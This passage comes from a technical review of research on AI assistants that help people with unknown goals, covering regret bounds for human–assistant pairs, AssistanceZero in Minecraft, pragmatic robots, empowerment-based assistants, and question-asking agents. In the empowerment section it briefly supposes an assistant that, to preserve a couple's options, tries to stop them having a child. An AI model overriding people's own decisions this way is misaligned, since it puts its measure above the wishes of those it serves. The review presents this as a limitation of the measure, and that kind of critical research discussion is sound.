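If we ignore everything except $T$ and $p$, the regret bound over a million rounds is 1,000 if the plan never changes, about 32,000 if it has 1,000 segments, and a million if it changes every round, which is no guarantee. So the assistant should adapt quickly, and the human should rarely change the plan.

The human keeps the plan stable with an algorithm from *Improved Differentially Private and Lazy Online Convex Optimization* (2023) that usually repeats its previous choice. It can keep its regret at order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, while switching only about $\sqrt{T}$ times. The rounding step also has to be stable, because if the human drew new trays every morning, the meaning of the buttons would keep changing even while the fractional plan stayed at half B and half C. The human draws the random numbers for the rounding once and reuses them,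 so the trays change only when the fractional plan does. The 63% guarantee holds on average over these random numbers, so a pair with an unlucky draw may do worse for a long time.

### Two rates

With about $\sqrt{T}$ segments, the tracking regret is of order $\sqrt{T\cdot\sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is larger than the coordinator's regret, so it determines the rate for the pair.

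The pair can get a regret rate of $\sqrt{T}$ if the human can tell the assistant about each change of plan. Before the game, they agree on a random sequence of button presses that announces a change and a list that translates further presses into assistant policies. Whenever the plan changes, the human plays the announcement and then the code for the new policy. With two buttons and a million rounds, the announcement is 40 presses long, so the probability of the human ever playing it by accident is at most one in a million. With three trays, there are nine possible policies, so four more presses are enough to identify one. Signalling each change of plan therefore takes 44 rounds, and in the worst case the pair earns nothing in any of them.

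Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two rates compare as follows:

| Rounds | Regret without a code | Per round | Regret with a code | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

To halve the average regret, the pair needs 16 times as many rounds without the code and four times as many with it.

However, the factors left out of this table are large. If the plan changes 1,000 times in a million rounds, the code alone takes up 44,000 rounds. If we set the unspecified constants in both theorems to 1 and keep all the other factors, the bound without a code is larger than the greatest possible regret until the game has lasted more than a billion rounds, even with two buttons and three trays. The bound with a code falls below the greatest possible regret after about four million rounds. These are worst-case upper bounds,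 and the work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how quickly a real pair would learn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the bounds' dependence on the numbers of actions may be loose, and they leave open whether a pair can reach $\sqrt{T}$ regret without agreeing on a code.

In the faster version, the assistant only decodes the new policy and follows it, so it never uses the rewards it sees. The $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee would therefore also hold for a learner that sees no rewards. But the assistant doesn't infer anything about the human's goals, because the human works out the whole plan and dictates the assistant's half.

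Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe the $\sqrt{T}$ rate as optimal up to logarithms. Their proof uses a game with one button and two preferences, where the assistant must find out which preference is very slightly more common. This shows that regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable against the full value of the best pair, but doesn't show the same for the 63% benchmark. In that game, an assistant that guesses at random is right half the time, while 63% of the best result is about 0.32 per round, so even random guessing has negative regret against that benchmark.

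### Preferences that respond to the pair

The guarantees also require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that linear regret is sometimes unavoidable if nature can choose each preference after seeing how the pair has played.

The smallest example has three preferences and two signals. Suppose the person wants tea, coffee or water in each round, each drink is on its own tray, and the two signals are buttons. In hindsight, the person wanted the rarest of the three drinks in at most a third of the rounds. A pair of policies that uses one button for each of the other two drinks would therefore have earned at least 2/3 per round.

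During the game, the pair earns at most 1/2 per round on average. Nature knows both algorithms and the history, though not the random choices that the two are about to make. The person can get a drink with probability above 1/2 only if there is a button for which the assistant brings that drink more than half of the time. Each button can favour only one drink in this way, so at least one of the three drinks has no such button. Nature makes the person want that drink. The regret is therefore at least

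$$\left(\frac{2}{3}-\frac{1}{2}\right)T = \frac{T}{6}$$

or about 167,000 over a million rounds.

This argument depends on the human and the assistant making their random choices separately. If they shared fresh random numbers hidden from nature, they could use them to choose one drink to leave out each morning, and the person would get any given drink with probability at least 2/3.

The $T/6$ regret is also measured against the full value of the best pair. With $\alpha = 1-1/e$, the benchmark in this example may be as low as 0.42 per round, which is below the argument's upper bound of 1/2 on what the pair earns. The same construction does give linear regret against the lower benchmark if there are at least four buttons and one more drink than buttons. With four buttons and five drinks, the best pair earns at least 4/5 per round, and 63% of that is 0.506, so the regret is at least 0.0057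 per round. This lower bound approaches 0.13 as the number of buttons grows.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare this result to those for learners that must limit how often they switch actions, a problem analysed in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018). Regret against an adaptive adversary must also be linear in that setting.

People's preferences respond to what they get, so someone who has had tea every day for a week may want coffee. This dependence breaks the assumption of a fixed sequence, although it is much milder than wanting whatever the assistant is worst at providing. It also makes the benchmark harder to interpret, since the best pair in hindsight would have served different drinks and so led to different preferences.

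### If the human doesn't follow the algorithm

The human in this model has to know the reward for every combination of button, tray and preference, remember all past preferences, and draw random samples from a probability distribution with one dimension for each button–tray pair. A computer could do this for them, but they would have to tell it their preferences, which it could then simply pass on to the assistant.

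The algorithm also requires patience from the person. Suppose the plan assigns tray B to button 1, but the assistant currently brings B only for button 2. A person who wants tea has to press button 1 and accept the wrong tray until the assistant learns. Most people would press button 2 instead. In the version with a code, they would also have to press 44 buttons unrelated to what they want on those mornings.

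If the human follows the plan but sometimes presses the wrong button, the decomposition still gives a bound for the version without a code. As long as the slips don't depend on what the assistant has done, the assistant's tracking guarantee applies to the buttons the human actually pressed, and each slip loses at most one unit of reward compared with the plan. The regret bound therefore rises by at most the number of slips. If the human slips in 1% of rounds, that adds at most 10,000 to the bound over a million rounds. With a constant slip rate, the bound is linear in $T$, as it was in coactive learning with a user who keeps making errors.

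The version with a code is much more fragile. A person who makes a mistake on 1% of presses makes at least one in 36% of 44-press messages. If the mistake is in the announcement, the assistant misses the change and keeps following the old policy until the next announcement. If it is in the last four presses, the assistant may switch to the wrong policy.

If the human plays by some other rule, only the assistant's own guarantee still holds. The assistant earns nearly as much as the best sequence of assistant policies with $p$ segments would have earned with the same button presses. The pair can still do badly. Suppose the three drinks with separate trays are equally common, and the person presses button 1 every morning whatever they want. The assistant's best option is to bring the same drink every time, so the pair earns 1/3 per round. The best pair would earn 2/3, and assistance regret is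 measured against 63% of that, or about 0.42. The assistance regret is therefore about 88,000 over a million rounds and keeps growing at the same rate, even though the assistant has no tracking regret.

Even the assistant's guarantee loses much of its meaning if the human reacts to the assistant, because the guarantee holds the button presses fixed. Arora and colleagues pointed out this flaw in ordinary regret. The prescribed human does not react to the assistant, because their plan depends only on past preferences and their own random numbers. A better assistant is unlikely to fix the problem for every human, since Loftin and Oliehoek showed that no algorithm learns to cooperate with all adaptive partners.

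Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume much less about the human. In their model, the preference doesn't change, and the human may use any no-regret algorithm. Let $f(T)$ be an upper bound on the human's total regret after $T$ rounds. A predictor sees the human's actions but no rewards, and tries to name the best action in every round. If it repeats the human's previous action, its total loss is at most $1+f(T)$, because it makes the same mistakes as the human one round later. If the task has states, it can repeat the human's last action in the same state, and the bound is $f(T)$ plus the number of states.

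This method doesn't require knowledge of how the human learns, but the predictor only observes, so it can't help the human learn faster. The predictor also learns only the human's favourite option, so if someone always has coffee, it has no basis for choosing a substitute when there is none.

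## 2024 to 2026: assistants tested with simulated and real people

Researchers have also built assistants that don't know the goal and tested them with simulated people, and sometimes with real ones. The tests measure how much of a task the pair finished, how much work the person had to do, or whether the assistant found the right goal, but none reports cumulative regret. These assistants mostly learn in advance and then have to help with a new goal within a single task, whereas the learner in the 2022 model improves over many episodes with one partner.

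### AssistanceZero: building a house from a hidden plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A human and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and only the human sees the plan. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each mistake. There are about $10^{400}$ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier experiments with such games. But houses have structure, so someone who lays out a rectangle probably wants walls on it.

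A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this task. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan places most blocks wrongly, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network reads the history of the game and gives four outputs:

- the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house
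- the probability of each possible next action by the human
- the value of the current situation
- the assistant actions that look most promising

A search program uses these outputs to try out possible continuations. If the network gives an 80% chance that a cell should hold stone and a 20% chance that it should stay empty, placing stone there is worth 0.6 on average, so the assistant has a reason to do it. If the chance of stone were 40%, the average would be −0.2 and waiting would be better. During training, the program has access to the plan and can correct the network's guesses. After training, the assistant observes only the blocks and both players' actions.

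Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistants with two simulated humans on houses that hadn't appeared in training:

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates recorded players | None | 70.8% | 200 |
| Imitates recorded players | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 |
| Imitates recorded players | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 |
| Imitates and plans | None | 90.0% | 245 |
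| Imitates and plans | Trained to copy a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 |
| Imitates and plans | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 |

The share completed is close to the joint reward if we ignore discounting, and a good planner can finish the whole house. The shortfall below the joint optimum therefore fell from about 29 to 20 percentage points with the first simulated human. With the second it fell from 10 to about 7, a change within the margin of error. We can't tell how much of the remaining shortfall a better assistant could have avoided, because calculating the best-commitment value would require solving the task exactly. The clearest benefit is that the second human needed 27% fewer actions, but this affects the reward only through discounting.

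### Choosing a human to train with

An assistant that has practised with an unrealistic simulated human may not help a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. Two learned to build by maximising reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, a method that plans by search. The PPO version included some randomness and approximated a Boltzmann-rational human. Three learned to imitate five people, who were recorded building 18 houses in total, half of them with a human assistant. The last three combined imitation with planning, so they sought high rewards while staying close to what the recorded players would do.

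The table shows the best imitation model, the best combined model and the two reward-based models. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probability to what real people did when building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 75% |
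| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models build much faster than people, and the imitation model builds more slowly because its small errors accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, and those trained with the reward-based models did worst. They attribute the poor results to the assumption that people are rational or Boltzmann-rational. The result is good evidence against near-perfect human models, but weaker evidence against the Boltzmann rule itself, since the PPO model learned from reward alone with a preset level of randomness. A model with a lower $\beta$, estimated from the recordings, might have predicted people better.

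In the study with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. The first was a practice round. They then built it alone, with an assistant trained to copy a human assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

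### A robot that expects the human to teach

The simulated builders don't choose their actions to inform the assistant, although the 2016 office-supplies example showed that a pair can gain if the human does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which a single informative action is enough. The human acts first in each step, and the robot sees the action before choosing its own, so the order is the reverse of the 2022 model's. The method builds up the robot's reasoning in four stages:

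1. A *solipsistic* human acts as if alone.
2. A *literal* robot infers the goal by assuming that the human is solipsistic.
3. A *pedagogic* human chooses the action that will get the best response from the literal robot.
4. A *pragmatic* robot infers the goal by assuming that the human is pedagogic.

In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot each add one more. The compact shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

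Suppose the robot initially gives the compact shape a probability of 20%. A solipsistic human who wants the compact shape always places a block at the side, while one who wants the tall shape does so half the time. After seeing a side block, the literal robot raises the probability of the compact shape only to $0.2/(0.2+0.8\times 0.5) = 1/3$ and puts its own block on top. If the human places the first block on top, the robot adds the side block. Either way they build the tall shape, so a human who wants the compact one can't get it. This happens whenever the initial probability is below 1/3, however rational the robot thinks the human is.

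The pedagogic human assumes that the literal robot sometimes errs. At an inverse temperature of 1, the literal robot follows a side block with a top block 66% of the time, and a top block with a side block 88% of the time. A human who wants the tall shape should therefore start on top, and one who wants the compact shape should start at the side. The pragmatic robot infers this and takes a side block as a clear sign of the compact shape. If the literal robot never erred, both openings would be equally good for the tall shape and the signal would disappear.

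Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own signals and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. As both sides approach perfect rationality, their reward approaches what it would be if the robot had known the goal from the start, so the pair's regret approaches zero even against the joint optimum. The time needed to compute the policies grows linearly with the number of goals and the number of actions on each side. The office-supplies game doesn't meet the second condition, because the human gives up 0.02 to teach the robot.

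Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pragmatic robot gives people more control even if they don't act pedagogically, but they don't test this. Their only test is a calculation of the robot's beliefs in the block example, for various initial probabilities and levels of rationality. The table gives the average scores we calculated for that example, out of a maximum of 2, if 20% of people want the compact shape and everyone follows their rule perfectly.

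| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Solipsistic | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic | 1.6 | 2 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with solipsistic humans because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, which the robot wrongly takes as a sign that they want the compact one. But it always builds the compact shape for people who want it, which the literal robot never does. People who notice the robot's habit can get the tall shape every time by starting on top. So the claim about control holds in this example, but the extra control lowers the average score until people learn to use it.

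### Increasing the human's influence

An assistant can also try to help without working out the goal at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that tries to increase the human's *empowerment*, meaning how much the human's actions affect what happens later. The measure is the mutual information between the human's current action $b_t$ and a future state $s^+$, added up over time:

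$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(b_t;\,s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

If every door around the cart is shut, the human's choice of direction gives zero bits of information about where the cart will end up. If four open doors lead to four separate rooms and the human chooses each equally often, the choice gives 2 bits.

To estimate this quantity, the method trains one model to predict future states from the current state and both agents' actions, and a second to predict them without the human's action. The assistant's reward is the amount by which including the human's action improves the prediction. The assistant therefore needs to observe states and actions, but not the joint reward.

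A theorem relates empowerment to the human's reward. If the human is Boltzmann-rational, all goals are equally likely and every state is reachable, then for $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the human's reward averaged over all possible goals is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. Because this bound applies to an average, it guarantees nothing for a person with one particular goal. The theorem also does not bound regret.

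The tests used simulated humans. In a grid where the assistant moves obstacles out of the human's way, the method did about as well as an older empowerment method with two obstacles and much better with five or more. In the cooking game Overcooked, it scored higher than all the alternatives in three kitchens. In one of them it scored 91, while an assistant that acted at random scored 69 and one that inferred the reward scored 39, so acting on a bad guess at the goal can be worse than acting at random.

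However, more influence isn't always better for the person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer options for holidays. An assistant that protected their options might try to stop them having the child. The two-door task from the 2022 section shows a smaller conflict. With $\beta = 2$ and both doors open, the human's choice carries about 0.53 bits of information about where the cart ends up. Locking the useless door reduces this to zero, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would leave both doors open, even though locking the useless one would save 12 points per 100 episodes.

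The measure also depends on how much the human's behaviour varies. If someone always takes the same action in a given state, that action carries no information, so their measured empowerment is zero whatever the assistant does.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to an assistant that suggests code. They trained it on programs that people had written, using a second language model to decide where each suggestion should stop. A suggestion continues as long as the combined probability of its text stays above a cut-off. If the cut-off were 50% and the next four pieces of text had probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 50%, the suggestion would include the first three, which have a combined probability of 68%, and leave out the fourth, which would lower it to 34%. The assistant thus writes the routine parts and leaves the decisions to the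 programmer.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the code they accepted. These results suggest that it interfered less with what people were trying to do. The study didn't measure how far their programs fell short of the best result.

### When to ask about the goal

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that asks the user a question only if it expects the benefit of the answer to outweigh the penalty for asking. A language model proposes goals the user might have and estimates how likely each one is. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers and checks how much they would improve its next action.

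Suppose one reading of a request has a probability of 60% and another 40%, acting on the right one is worth 1, and acting on the wrong one is worth 0. If asking a question subtracts 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9 and acting immediately is worth 0.6. But if the user can correct a wrong answer, and the correction subtracts only 0.1, acting immediately is worth 0.96, so the assistant shouldn't ask. The greedy algorithms of 2022 never make this calculation. REVOIR still looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because of what it allows the assistant to ask next.

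In a simulated household task, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' hidden preferences. An assistant trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. All the users were simulated, but REVOIR's model of the user differed from the program that played the user, so the test didn't assume that REVOIR had a perfect model of its human partner.

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested whether 14 language models could find out what a vague user wanted. After the conversation, each model had to pick the user's task from 15 candidates. On average they picked correctly 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computing tasks, compared with 7% for random guessing. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level, so the results don't show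 what the best models of late 2026 can do.

In a smaller shopping test with five products and less vague users, people in the assistant's role picked correctly 48% of the time. The best model scored 37%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the median model scored about 25%. When the models read the human assistants' conversations, their median rose to 49.5%. The models could infer the goal from good answers but hadn't asked the questions needed to get those answers.

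Training can improve an assistant's questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed up to 15 details from image descriptions and trained an assistant to recover them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, training raised the share recovered from 28% to 78%. Since a perfect questioner could recover everything, the remaining 22% is close to a regret against the joint optimum, measured for a single task. Without questions, the assistant recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking rather than guessing.

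They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. Participants described an image they could see, and the assistant asked questions for as long as they were willing to answer. With the trained assistant, the generated images matched significantly better, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time. Training with simulated users who ran out of patience gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient too.

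### What the tests imply for the regret theorems

The 2022 no-regret proof requires a partner who responds optimally. The Minecraft recordings are evidence against this assumption, since the reward-maximising models were too fast and predicted people poorly. The recordings also suggest that people's actions depend on more than the current state and goal. The best imitation model had a prediction error of 1.89 with the game's history and 2.13 without it. The history might matter because people remember and adapt, or because it shows how skilled a player is. Only the first explanation would be a problem for a model with a fixed partner.

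No test gave people the assistant's complete policy in advance, although the 2022 model assumes they have it. The Minecraft participants received no information about their assistants and still benefited from AssistanceZero, so an assistant can help people who don't know its policy, even if the proofs require that knowledge.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the assistant observes the reward after every round. AssistanceZero helped people without observing it, but only after training on thousands of games in which the program was given the goal. This supports the idea that an assistant can work without rewards from the person it is helping, but not that it can learn everything from that person's behaviour alone. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' other main requirement is that the human follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which these studies do not support. Participants acted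 as they liked, and in the image study they stopped answering when they had had enough.

The tests can't show whether people's goals stay fixed, because the researchers usually supplied the goal as a building plan, an image or a product. Dai and colleagues compared their simulated shoppers with real ones, and assistants found the right product 42% of the time with simulated shoppers and 41% with real ones. But the real shoppers already knew which product they were supposed to want. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't fully capture people who are unsure of their goal, contradict themselves or change their minds.
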